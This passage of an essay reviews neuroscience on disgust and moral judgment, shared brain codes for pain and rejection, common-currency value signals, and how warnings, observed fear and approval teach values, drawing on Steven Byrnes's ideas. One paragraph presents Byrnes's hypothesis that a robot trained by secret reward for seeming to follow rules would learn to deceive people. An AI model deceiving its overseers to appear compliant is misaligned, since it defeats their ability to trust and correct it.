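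Other kinds of discomfort may make moral judgments harsher at least as effectively as disgust does. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, asked people to judge offenses with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. Those in the ice water group judged most harshly. In a second experiment, imitation vomit led to harsher punishment for purity violations than for other wrongs, while ice water led to harsher punishment for the other wrongs. This looks like a small effect specific to disgust alongside a broader effect of feeling bad.

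Studies of personality have a similar problem. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) combined data on 72,443 people and found that those who are more easily disgusted judge wrongs more harshly, with a correlation of 0.23. But Landy and Piazza's *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust* found that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts more extreme judgments of many kinds, including non-moral ones, so some people may simply react strongly to everything.

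### One brain region, two codes

Researchers have also compared social rejection with physical pain. *Pain(less) cleansing* describes a 2003 experiment by Naomi Eisenberger and colleagues in which people lay in a scanner and played a virtual game of catch until the other players left them out. Exclusion increased activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that also responds to physical pain, and in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex hidden in the side of the brain. Ethan Kross and colleagues (2011) studied a more painful kind of rejection. They showed people photographs of partners who had recently left them and compared the brain's response with its response to painful heat on the skin. The two responses overlapped, even in regions that process bodily sensation.

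Later work has confirmed only part of this. *Pain Processing after Social Exclusion and Its Relation to Rejection Sensitivity* cites a meta-analysis in which rejection activated the anterior insula and a lower part of the anterior cingulate, but not the upper part identified in the 2003 experiment.

Even if rejection and physical pain activated exactly the same brain regions, this would be weak evidence that rejection hurts the way a burn does, because a region that responds to many states can't reliably show which one is present. Suppose the insula becomes active in 80% of experiments on pain and in 40% of experiments on other things. If the probability of pain was 50% before the scan, an active insula raises it to only 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. Some researchers think that the insula and cingulate respond to anything that demands attention, painful or not.

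Two functions can also use the same region but produce different patterns of activity in it. A scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes that each contain many thousands of neurons. In a region of four voxels, for example, pain might raise activity by 3, 3, 1 and 1, and rejection might raise it by 3, 1, 3 and 1. The average rise is 2 in both cases, so a study that compares averages would find no difference. But the correlation between the two patterns is zero. A readout that adds the first two voxels and subtracts the last two gives 3 + 3 − 1 − 1 = 4 for pain and 3 + 1 − 3 − 1 = 0 for rejection. Other parts of the brain could distinguish pain from rejection in the same way.

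Choong-Wan Woo and colleagues (2014) found separate patterns of brain activity for painful heat and romantic rejection, even within regions that both activated. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* compared scans of 165 people in physical pain with several known patterns. The scans matched the pattern for social rejection about a quarter as strongly as the pattern for pain. The weaker match was still statistically reliable, so the two experiences are at least somewhat related.

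The same separation appears between a person's own pain and the pain they see in others. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) identified one brain pattern that predicted how much pain people felt and another that predicted how much pain they thought someone else was feeling. Neither pattern predicted the other kind of pain better than chance. The scans could still miss individual neurons that respond to both, because each voxel averages over many neurons.

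Corrado Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2016) tested pain, disgust and unfair treatment in one experiment, including cases where participants only watched someone else experience them. They found that some parts of the insula and cingulate had activity patterns shared between different kinds of unpleasantness, while other parts had patterns specific to one kind. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (2025) describes a common interpretation of such overlap, that it reflects arousal or negative feeling in general rather than pain.

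Experiments that interfere with pain fit that interpretation. The 2025 paper notes that drugs which block the body's opioids alter brain responses both to one's own pain and to other people's. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* found that hypnotic pain relief also weakens the response to someone else's pain. But *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* tested for a more specific link. The researchers gave 45 people a placebo gel that reduced pain in the right hand only, then showed them pictures of left and right hands in painful situations. The gel did not change people's pain ratings or brain responses for right hands relative to left hands. If observers used the sensory circuits for their own right hands to judge a stranger's right hand, the gel should have made a difference.

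### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition, lack the innate pain signal. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress at the injuries. At four, she broke a bone in her foot, again without the usual reaction. By five, she had stopped biting her fingers because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. The sight of blood also upset her by then. She had never learned from pain that blood was bad, so her dislike of it must have had another source, possibly her parents' alarm.

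Adults with the condition can also judge other people's pain. In a brain-imaging study by Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2009), summarized in *Walking a fine line*, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate responded to images of painful events both in people who had never felt pain and in a comparison group. A person therefore does not need to have felt pain for these regions to respond to someone else's. *Pain suffering and the self* adds that such patients become distressed at pictures of bodily damage, so they do more than recognize that it is harmful.

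But they do not always respond like other people. An earlier study by Danziger's group (2006) found that they recognized pain from facial expressions about as well as others did. When they saw an injury without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, though, they tended to rate it as less painful than others did and to find it less upsetting.

In the imaging study, patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy also showed more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when they watched others in pain. They may have been using what they knew about people to work out what the victim felt, so we can't conclude from their intact judgments that they reach them in the usual way. The condition also removes only one of many unpleasant signals. The British girl seemed to feel temperature normally, and most patients have presumably known fear, nausea and loneliness. The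 studies are also small because the condition is so rare, and a brain that develops without pain may organize itself differently.

People who lose bodily sensation later in life are a poor test of whether learning about pain needs the innate signal, because they learned about pain before their injuries. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* found that people with complete injuries to the upper-back part of the spinal cord scored lower than healthy people on concern for others and on taking their perspective. But chronic pain seemed to make people less inclined to help, so the lower scores may come from the pain rather than the loss of sensation.

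### What the brain does reuse

The evidence best supports a limited form of reuse, in which wrongs, nausea, pain and rejection seem to share a general unpleasantness and some of the brain activity that goes with it. Disgust makes a small additional contribution when a wrong is physically revolting. The results count against the stronger claims that people use nausea to judge a bribe, or that the brain treats exclusion from a game as an injury. People who read about a corrupt judge in the newspaper are probably much more angry than nauseated, whatever they call the feeling.

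Byrnes's theory is compatible with all of this. It doesn't require injustice to trigger the brain's predictor of nausea. If these responses mainly have badness in common, the predictor of valence matters more than the predictor of nausea, provided the brain rates very different things on one scale. His theory can also explain why a child who can't feel pain dislikes blood, because fear or a need for her parents' approval could have supplied the labels instead.

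That flexibility is also a weakness, because the theory could still have explained the results if the bitter drink had worked or if people without pain had been indifferent to injury. A fairer test would create the disgust in the laboratory, so that the experimenters know which labels the predictor received. Landy and Goodwin describe a study close to this, in which volunteers learned to associate the word "part" with disgust and then read stories about wrongdoing, half of which contained the word. They judged those stories no more harshly than the rest. But a single word may add too little to a story's meaning to change how wrong the act seems. Attaching disgust to a character or a type of act would test the theory more directly.

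## Does the brain rate money, causes and other people's welfare on one scale?

When the accountant took her pay cut, she weighed money against the freedom of strangers, two things with no common unit. Many neuroscientists think the brain makes such choices by giving every option a value in one common currency and picking the option with the highest value. Byrnes's valence would be such a currency. The common-currency hypothesis also holds that two overlapping frontal regions represent this value: the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), just above the eyes, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

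### Juice, snacks and money

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between different juices in varying amounts. Such choices reveal how much a monkey values one juice relative to another. If a monkey is equally likely to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, it values them equally.

*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three kinds of neuron found in the experiment. Offer value cells tracked the value of one particular juice. Taste cells signaled only which juice the monkey chose. Chosen value cells tracked the value of whatever the monkey chose, so they would respond equally to one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice if the monkey valued them equally. Chosen value cells are the best evidence for a common currency, because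 a neuron that tracks only apple juice could be measuring value on a scale specific to that juice.

These signals did not depend on which side a juice appeared. The signal for apple juice also stayed the same whether the alternative was grape juice or water. If every option has a fixed value like this, a monkey cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, since that would require V(A) > V(B) > V(C) > V(A). *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* later complicated this account slightly. It reports on 786 OFC neurons in two monkeys, some of which encoded the value of the high-effort or low-effort option rather than the value of a type of juice.

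OFC neurons also adjust when the range of available amounts changes, so that the same firing rates cover the new range. Full adjustment seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials. This adjustment would help someone who chooses between ice creams one day and cars the next, but it means a firing rate indicates how good something is only relative to what else has been on offer recently.

Chib and colleagues (2009) scanned volunteers who were making real purchasing decisions about food, other consumer goods and monetary gambles. Activity in a single area of the vmPFC rose with the value of all three. As with pain and rejection, though, the area could have a different pattern of activity for each.

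Two members of that team and a new colleague tested for separate patterns in 2013. They had 13 people bid up to four euros for an 80% chance of receiving each of 120 items, which were foods, sums of money or trinkets. The researchers removed each brain region's average activity from the data, trained a computer program to tell high-value from low-value items in one category by the remaining pattern, and tested it on the other categories. In the upper part of the vmPFC, the program succeeded for all six pairings of training and test categories. For example, a program trained on snacks could pick out the larger sums of money. Lower down, in the inner part of the OFC, the researchers found patterns for food and for trinkets that did not transfer. The brain apparently has value signals specific to some categories as well as a general one.

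The general score does not seem to depend on how the information arrives either. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, scanned 26 people who chose between a sure 10 shekels and lotteries that they either read on a screen or heard through headphones. The researchers estimated a lottery's value as

SV = p × Xᵅ

where p is the chance of winning, X is the prize and α captures the person's taste for risk. A program trained on the brain's response to lotteries that people had read could decode the value of ones they had heard, and the reverse. This matters for the accountant, who learned about the prisoners partly from a screen and partly over the phone.

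### Charities and lives at risk

Researchers have since found similar signals for things that no innate detector could recognize. Hare and colleagues (2010) studied people deciding about donations to charity, and found value signals in the vmPFC that drew on regions involved in understanding other people. Shenhav and Greene (2010) used hypothetical rescues that varied in the number of lives at risk and the probability of success. To compare these rescues, a person has to combine the two numbers. For example, someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors would rate a 50% chance of saving ten people the same as saving five for certain. Activity in the OFC tracked the value that people placed on each combination of lives and probability.

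*Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reviews evidence that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) becomes more active when players split money fairly or cooperate, and that its activity predicts what people will choose when they buy films for someone else. The review treats these findings as support for an extended common currency, in which the same neurons would encode the value of both a snack and a stranger's welfare.

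It is less certain that the same neurons encode social and nonsocial values. In *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations*, Tusche and Hutcherson (2018) predicted the value of options from vmPFC patterns in both food and social choices. Two separate codes in one region would also make this possible, as the food and trinket patterns show. Messimeris and colleagues add that few scanning studies have compared social and nonsocial values in the same experiment, and that recordings in monkeys and people have begun to reveal neurons that may respond selectively to one or the other. So the evidence for a single code is much better for snacks and money than for causes.

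People may also assign value to things only when they have a reason to. Motoki, Sugiura and Kawashima (2019), in *Common neural value representations of hedonic and utilitarian products*, had 27 people bid on fun books and useful books. The ventral striatum, a deep brain structure with a dense supply of dopamine, tracked the value of both kinds. When the same people instead counted the figures and lines of text on the covers, the researchers found no shared value signal. A null result from 27 people is not strong evidence, but it raises the possibility that viewers assign no value to an injustice on the evening news until someone asks them for money.

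### Value, importance and confidence

Most of these experiments used only things that people like. The more someone likes a reward, the more it matters to them, so a region that seems to track value might instead be tracking importance, or salience.

*Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (Zhang, Fanning and colleagues, 2017) separated value from salience by including unpleasant outcomes. Eighteen people saw shapes that predicted winning money, losing money, seeing a pleasant face or getting an electric shock on the ankle, and rated each shape from 1 to 9. The researchers measured value by the rating and salience by the rating's squared distance from the midpoint, (rating − 5)². Shapes rated 1 and 9 are therefore at opposite ends in value but have the same salience, 16.

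Activity in the vmPFC followed value and showed no reliable effect of salience, while activity in the ventral striatum followed both. Activity in the anterior insula followed salience, which fits the suspicion from pain research that this region responds to anything that demands attention. The vmPFC result supports a real value signal, but with only 18 people, the study could have missed an effect of salience there. The result also came from a region the researchers had picked in advance from earlier studies. When they searched the whole brain, they found value signals in the outer OFC and the parietal cortex instead.

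The vmPFC may also track confidence. Shapiro and Grafton (2020), in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, offered 28 people money that came with painful shocks. The region's activity tracked the offer's value while people considered it, then their confidence when they committed to a decision. A strong signal when someone gives to charity could therefore mean that they care a lot about the cause or that they find the decision easy.

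### Choosing without a common scale

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, consider the more radical possibility that the brain does not represent value at all. Part of their case is that economists use "value" to mean numbers inferred from people's choices. These numbers need only describe the choices, so they can be accurate without matching anything in the brain, just as an equation can describe a planet's orbit without the planet solving it.

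Brain activity can correlate with value even in someone who never computes it. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) discusses a simple rule that allows this, which is to choose only on the attribute where two options differ most. Suppose job A beats job B by d₁ on pay and by d₂ on usefulness, with a negative number where it loses. Someone who adds up the advantages picks A when d₁ + d₂ > 0. Someone who uses the rule picks A when the number with the larger absolute value is positive. The sum has the same sign as that number, so both people always make the same choice.

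Defenders of the common currency reasonably reply that the person already needs a common scale to judge whether the jobs differ more in pay or in usefulness, because that judgment compares a gap in pay with a gap in usefulness.

Walasek and Brown themselves go further, arguing that people compare options only by a standard that suits the situation, and that no higher scale ranks the standards. Their example is a university choosing between two researchers. One has an h-index (a measure of how often others cite a researcher's work) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. If the university cares only about research or only about teaching, the choice is easy. If it cares about both, nothing determines whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching.

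Someone in this position can still rank the options by each standard and count the wins, but that sometimes leads in circles. Walasek and Brown illustrate this with three apartments:

| | Size | Location | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | middle | best | worst |
| Apartment 2 | worst | middle | best |
| Apartment 3 | best | worst | middle |

Apartment 1 beats apartment 2 on location and size, apartment 2 beats apartment 3 on location and rent, and apartment 3 beats apartment 1 on rent and size, so someone who compares two at a time and picks the one that wins on more attributes will choose inconsistently. People also make inconsistent choices in experiments. For example, how much they will pay for pain relief depends heavily on how much money they have available, which would be odd if the brain had a fixed exchange rate between money and pain.

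A common scale whose range adjusts to the options on offer might also produce some of these inconsistencies. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that the choices of people and animals are usually consistent. Extreme cases also seem to involve a trade-off. In an example from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would not hesitate to take a treatment that raises her risk of miscarriage by 0.00001. Walasek and Brown answer that a simple rule could also produce that decision.

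The same doubt applies to the accountant. She might have followed a rule such as "take the more useful job as long as it covers the rent," which needs no exchange rate between salaries and prisoners freed. One way to check would be to vary the pay cut and the number of people freed. If the largest pay cut she would accept rises with the number freed, she is making a trade-off rather than following that rule.

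### When the region is damaged or disrupted

Correlations cannot show whether people need the vmPFC or OFC to value things, and experiments on animals have given conflicting results. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation of the OFC in monkeys disrupted the comparison between juices without changing how much each was worth to them. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found that rats chose normally with the inner part of the OFC switched off. Differences between species may explain part of the conflict. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (Stott and Redish, 2015) reports that researchers have mostly failed to find abstract value signals in the rat OFC, and that value-related signals appear throughout the brain, even in the visual cortex.

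Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals do not need the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. They describe an alternative view, in which the OFC represents the structure of a situation so that the brain can predict outcomes, including valuable ones. If so, the OFC would matter more for abstract goods, such as an unfamiliar charity, because a person has to work out their value.

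The most famous patient with frontal damage is Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railroad foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his head. His doctor reported that Gage would not take $1,000 for a few pebbles from a riverbed. A later patient, EVR, could spend hours deciding where to eat, driving to each restaurant to see how busy it was. He put all his savings into a business with a man who had been fired from his company, and went bankrupt.

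Messimeris and colleagues' review of group studies describes milder deficits. Patients with vmPFC damage still enjoy winning money, and they can learn which of several options reliably pays. They have more trouble when values change. For instance, they keep choosing a cue for a particular food after they have eaten their fill of it. Some studies also found that they were more likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In 2011 Padoa-Schioppa and Cai took one such result to mean that OFC damage destroys the ability to compute or compare values. In later evidence, the effect is small where it appears at all, and patients' preferences vary more from one occasion to the next but remain basically consistent. So if the brain does use a common currency, that currency does not depend on the vmPFC alone.

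The damage seems to affect some aspects of value more than others. *Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) describes patients who gave normal weight to politicians' attractiveness but too little to their competence. When judging paintings, patients relied on visual balance as much as other people did but gave less weight to emotion. In a third experiment, patients chose well between unfamiliar objects when they could judge each feature separately and add up the results, but not when an object's value depended on a particular combination of two features.

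The predictor in the sour-milk example had the same weakness, because a weighted sum could not represent "spoiled and on the tongue." Injustice often depends on a combination too. Imprisoning an innocent person is unjust, although prison is not always unjust and innocence is not bad. Patients also seem to have difficulty combining harm and intent. When they judge what someone else did, they rely more than other people do on whether it caused harm and less on whether the person meant to cause it. They are also more willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

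It is harder to say whether these patients care less about others. They give less money to strangers, even those who are suffering, and return less to people who have trusted them with money. But in one study they were more likely than other people to cooperate in a game in which players pay into a shared pot. Early experiments found that they rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than other people did. In a later experiment, they did so only when the money was an abstract amount to be paid later, and behaved normally when the cash was in front of them. A more recent study found them more willing than others to accept unfair offers. Such studies often include ten patients or fewer, most of them with damage on only one side of the brain, so some of these contradictions may be noise.

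Damage to the vmPFC tends to have more severe effects in early childhood than in adulthood. This may be because the region helps people learn what to value, and an adult who loses it has already stored much of that learning elsewhere. But early damage also disrupts the development of regions that depend on the vmPFC, so we can't conclude from severity alone that learning is the reason.

### Where the scores come from

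The imaging results are good evidence that the brain scores abstract goods, but they provide little evidence about where the scores came from. Suppose the accountant's brain gives the charity a score of 0.6. A predictor trained on innate signals might have produced that score by extending her reactions to pain and confinement. It might also have come from her parents' approval, or she might have worked it out by imagining the prisoners' lives. In each case, a scanner would measure something like V(x), which doesn't show which labels trained the weights.

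People learn to value money, yet the general value code in the 2013 experiment covered money as well as it covered snacks. A value score therefore reveals little about its origin. The researchers found no separate pattern for money, possibly because money has no taste or smell and is useful only for what it buys.

Sescousse and colleagues (2010) found that money engaged a part of the OFC farther forward than erotic images did. In the 2013 experiment, the pattern for food similarly grew weaker toward the front of the inner OFC (r = −0.52), while the pattern for trinkets grew stronger (r = 0.54). One interpretation is that values close to innate signals sit toward the back and more abstract ones toward the front, perhaps because the brain builds the abstract values on the others.

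That would fit Byrnes's theory, but the rewards being compared differ in more than abstractness. An erotic image is rewarding in itself, whereas money is a means to later rewards. Trinkets can be seen and held, so they are not much like justice. Even a perfect gradient would show only that the brain handles abstract values in a different place, because those values could come from teaching or reasoning as easily as from innate signals.

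Experimenters would learn more by changing an innate signal and seeing which scores change. They already do this with food, by feeding people until they are full and checking whether they still choose the cue that predicts it. There is no obvious way to do the same with justice.

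## Can words and other people's reactions teach a value without experience?

The accountant has never been in prison, so if her predictors need innate signals as labels, it is hard to see what labeled wrongful convictions for her. Other people could have given her predictors several different things to learn from. They can tell her what will happen, as when a parent warns a child that the stove is hot. They can show fear or pain when they react to something in front of her. They can also approve or disapprove of what she says and does.

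### A warning about a shock that never comes

*Individual Differences in Spontaneous Expressive Suppression Predict Amygdala Responses to Fearful Stimuli* describes a method psychologists use to study verbal warnings. Experimenters attach an electrode to a volunteer's wrist and find the strongest shock the person can stand. They then say that a shock may come while a square of one color is on the screen, but never with a square of another color, and that there will be one to three shocks in all. Neither square actually comes with a shock.

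Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues scanned people during this kind of task in *Activation of the left amygdala to a cognitive representation of fear* (2001). The left amygdala was more active when people saw the threatening cue than when they saw the safe one. This difference correlated with skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with fear.

No shock arrived, so no innate signal labeled the cue as dangerous. The warning may have changed only the predictor's input, not its weights. People already know that shocks are unpleasant, so their predictors give the feature "shock" a high weight, say 1. If the warning makes a blue square bring a shock to mind at a strength of 0.6, the prediction is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, even though the square itself has a weight of 0. Alternatively, the brain might use that 0.6 as the label, as in Byrnes's defer-to-predictor mode, and the square would gradually gain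 a weight of its own.

When someone takes the warning back, the fear should vanish at once if the words only changed the input, but some fear should remain if the square has gained its own weight.

### What happens when the danger moves

Atlas, Doll and colleagues (2016), in *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, tested how people combine what they are told with the shocks they experience. People saw two angry male faces, one of which came with a mild shock a third of the time. Every twenty trials the faces swapped roles. The experimenters announced each swap to 30 people and left another 38 to discover it for themselves. The main analyses used the 20 people in each group whose skin responses showed that they had learned, before the first swap, which face came with the shock.

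The researchers modeled the expectation of a shock, V, with the usual error-correcting rule and added a step for the announcement:

V(A) ← (1 − ρ)V(A) + ρV(B)

and the same for B with the faces exchanged. If ρ is 1, the two expectations trade places completely, and if ρ is 0, the announcement has no effect. The best fit to the informed group's skin responses was ρ = 0.943. So if the dangerous face had a value of 0.30 and the safe one 0, the announcement would lower the first to about 0.02 and raise the second to about 0.28. Fits to each person separately gave a lower average, 0.69, with a wide spread, so some people's bodies followed the announcement much less closely than others'.

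Learning from experience alone was far slower. In the group that heard no announcements, the best-fitting learning rate was 0.042. The formerly dangerous face appeared eight times without a shock before the next swap, so at that rate 71% (0.958⁸) of the original fear would remain. In the informed group, skin responses reversed before any shock had confirmed the announcement.

Activity in the striatum and OFC also reversed with the announcement, but amygdala activity followed the shocks people had received, whether or not anyone had told them about the swap. Among informed people, those whose amygdala responded most strongly to the old danger showed the least change in skin responses.

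This looks like both possibilities, in different brain regions. The striatum and OFC seem to use input that a sentence can change, while the amygdala seems to have weights that only shocks can train. This also fits Byrnes's guess that predictors of bodily reactions in the amygdala have their own genetically fixed teaching signals. But Phelps and colleagues found that the amygdala responded to words alone. Atlas and colleagues suggest that it may respond more to verbal threats when there are no real shocks to learn from. They also consider that its activity might track how reliable the outcomes are, and so how fast to learn, rather than the expected shock. That information may come only from experience.

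The amygdala result needs some caution. The researchers chose angry faces partly because earlier work had found it harder to talk people out of fearing them, so it might have been easier to talk people out of a fear of flowers. In at least one other experiment, though, telling people that the shocks were over and removing the electrode eliminated fear of both angry and happy faces. The amygdala is also hard to scan. *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing* (Kredlow, Fenster and colleagues, 2021) reports that recent meta-analyses of threat learning fail to find changes there. Standard scans blur activity over more than 10 millimeters, while the whole amygdala has about the volume of a 10-millimeter cube.

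Studies of patients provide better evidence that the amygdala matters. Damage to the left amygdala weakens the body's response to a verbal warning. Kredlow and colleagues report that, after real shocks, people with amygdala damage had weak skin responses to the warning cue but could still say which cue predicted the shock. People with hippocampal damage and an intact amygdala had trouble saying which cue predicted it. So someone can know that a thing is dangerous and explain why without reacting to it in the usual way. But the separation is incomplete, because patients who had lost part of one temporal lobe, where the amygdala lies, did show skin responses to a shock cue when they also rated how much they expected the shock.

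The striatum and OFC results are more encouraging for abstract values. If a sentence can immediately change value signals there, a colleague could have changed the accountant's value signals over the phone. But in all these experiments, the words transferred the badness of a shock to a face or a square. They didn't make people dislike something unconnected to anything they already disliked.

### Advice that changes later lessons

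Words can also affect how people learn from later experience. When Bradley Doll and colleagues (2009) gave people false advice about which option was good, the advice biased what they then learned by trial and error. One explanation is that the prefrontal cortex maintains the instruction and influences learning in the striatum, so that outcomes that agree with the advice affect learning more.

A small bias of this kind can have a lasting effect. Suppose an option wins 40% of the time. An unbiased predictor that scores a win as 1 and a loss as 0 will settle near 0.4. If false advice makes each win count twice as much as each loss, the predictor settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

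0.4 × 2 × (1 − V) = 0.6 × V

which gives V ≈ 0.57. A losing option now looks like a winning one. If the person later forgets the advice, the score stays until further experience corrects it, and the person may reasonably believe that it came from experience alone.

Something similar happens with children's fears. Field and Storksen-Coulson gave six- to eight-year-olds threatening information about an unfamiliar animal, and found that a bad encounter with an animal had a stronger effect when such information came first. A child who grows up hearing that the police lie could learn something quite different from an arrest on her street than a child who sees the same arrest but grew up hearing that the police never lie.

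### Watching someone else get hurt

Watching someone else's reaction may provide a real label. A frightened face can itself be unpleasant to see, and *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* cites evidence that seeing one works in place of a shock in both humans and monkeys. The observer's innate reaction to the face could then train a predictor to respond to whatever the other person was afraid of.

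In *Learning fears by observing others* (2007), people in a scanner watched someone else receive an unpleasant treatment, knowing they would face the same treatment later. Their amygdala became active while they watched and again when they were in that situation themselves, even though they had never experienced the treatment. This resembles learning from one's own shocks. The result is less informative about concern for others, because the observers had good reason to worry about themselves.

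They could also have treated the film as a warning and worked out what was coming. An earlier experiment by Andreas Olsson and Phelps helps separate the two explanations. People learned to fear a face through their own shocks, by watching someone else's distress, or from a verbal warning. The experimenters then showed the faces both normally and masked, with another picture following so quickly that people did not consciously see the face. *Social modulation of decision-making* reports that fear learned from shocks or from watching appeared whether or not people consciously saw the face, but fear learned from a warning appeared only when they did.

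We would expect this if warnings work through the evaluator's input. A warning can frighten someone only if the face reminds them of it, and a face they haven't noticed may not. Watching another person's distress seems to attach a weight to the face itself, as a shock does.

The difference may shrink when the words describe someone's reaction. In two experiments, with 60 and 190 participants, people either watched a person show distress near something or read a description of this. Across the larger set of experiments that included these two, descriptions reliably changed people's behavior, but results were mixed on whether they did so as strongly as watching. The accountant may therefore have learned more from a vivid account of a prisoner's family than from a table of conviction rates.

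People can also learn that something is safe by watching others. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes a study in which watching a film of other children happily approaching a wooden box made young children less inclined to avoid it.

### Snakes but not flowers

Experiments with monkeys suggest that a companion's fear can teach an animal to fear some things but not others. Susan Mineka and colleagues first showed that monkeys can learn fear from their parents. Six young monkeys with no fear of snakes watched their parents react to real, toy and model snakes. Five of the six quickly became afraid, and according to *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance*, their fear carried over to new places and to other things that resembled snakes.

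Michael Cook and Mineka then edited videos so that a monkey appeared terrified of either a snake or flowers. Monkeys that watched the videos learned to fear snakes but not flowers. Both versions showed a frightened monkey, so a lack of labels cannot explain the difference.

The learning rule can accommodate this if each feature i has its own learning rate:

Δwᵢ = αᵢ(label − V)xᵢ

With α = 0.5 for "snake" and 0.01 for "flower", one fearful reaction gives a snake a weight of 0.5 and a flower a weight of 0.01. The genome cannot easily set a learning rate for a learned concept, but a crude innate detector of snakelike shapes could control when the fear predictor learns, as in Byrnes's account of spiders. The monkeys may instead have started with a weak innate fear of snakes, which the videos only had to strengthen slightly and did not teach from scratch.

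Either way, innate limits on teaching seem to make it hard to teach people to value justice. A wrongful conviction has no characteristic shape, so a predictor with such limits should learn as little from other people's alarm at it as from their alarm at a flower. If watching other people's alarm were the only way to acquire a value, children might easily pick up their parents' fear of snakes but hardly any of their outrage at corruption.

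But people learn to fear colored squares from a single sentence, so the monkeys' limits don't apply to every way humans learn fear. In experiments that paired shocks with masked pictures, which people could not consciously see, they learned to fear angry faces, snakes and spiders, but not happy faces, flowers or mushrooms. A person who consciously understands a warning can learn to see almost anything as dangerous. So the innate limits may be strongest for learning that bypasses the world model's concepts, whereas learning an abstract value requires those concepts.

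### Approval as a label

Unlike warnings and shared fear, approval can arrive just as someone is having or expressing an abstract thought. Suppose the accountant, aged nine, says at dinner that it was unfair to punish the whole class for what one boy did. Her father looks at her and smiles. An innate detector could plausibly respond to a smiling face, which would give her brain a label for what she was thinking when she spoke.

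Approval Reward is Byrnes's name for the innate drive behind this. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he writes that it is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. You feel good when the other person seems to feel good and bad when they seem to feel bad, so you want them to like you and what you are doing. (A related drive, Sympathy Reward, makes other people's happiness matter to you even when they are not thinking about you.) Approval Reward also generalizes to situations where the other person is absent and you only imagine what they would think, which Byrnes believes happens perhaps thousands of times a day.

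Approval Reward would help explain how people work toward things they have never experienced. An 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor in fifteen years has never been rewarded for being one. In Byrnes's view, she takes a chemistry class because the plan already makes her proud. Someone saving for a car enjoys telling friends about their progress, or imagining telling them. Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain why people can crave candy and wish they didn't. The craving comes from other innate drives, and the wish mostly reflects what their friends and heroes would admire.

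Byrnes argues that approval can teach people to do more than look good, because their reward circuits respond to thoughts as well as to events. A child who returns a lost wallet with nobody around can still feel good at the thought of how her grandmother would see it. But if a robot's owner secretly pressed a reward button whenever the robot seemed to follow a rule, Byrnes thinks the robot would learn to want people to notice it following rules, and would deceive them when that worked better.

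This answer is only partial, because she could get the same feeling from planning a lie that makes her grandmother proud. Byrnes thinks that "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty, because people immediately react to how someone comes across.

Approval may also have trouble explaining how people came to punish wrongs. One of Byrnes's readers objected that punishing a liar wins approval only where people already see punishment as a sign of valuing honesty, so approval could sustain the custom but not start it. Byrnes suggested in reply that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, as when one sister wants sushi, the other wants pizza, and their parents will buy only one. Everyone learns from such quarrels that anger at someone usually means disliking what they are doing. A person can then show an admired friend that she values honesty by getting angry at a liar. This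 explanation is plausible, but Byrnes admits that he has not worked out how a quarrel turns a friend into an enemy.

### Two ways to become proud of something

If approval teaches values, it matters whose approval counts and for what. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two ways a person can come to be proud of a trait, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

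On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends or favorite celebrities admire people who know about wine. When he talks about wine, his friends are pleased, and their pleasure rewards him. Later, just imagining their reaction is rewarding. He could have become just as proud of knowing about Disney princesses if the older children he looked up to at school had cared about those instead.

On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves the taste of wine. He enjoys hearing other people talk about it, and some of that enjoyment turns into admiration for them. Since they would admire a fellow connoisseur, Approval Reward makes him proud to be one. Byrnes also suspects a more direct mechanism, in which Bob's pleasure in wine gets mixed into his thoughts about how other people see him, but Byrnes is still unsure how this would work.

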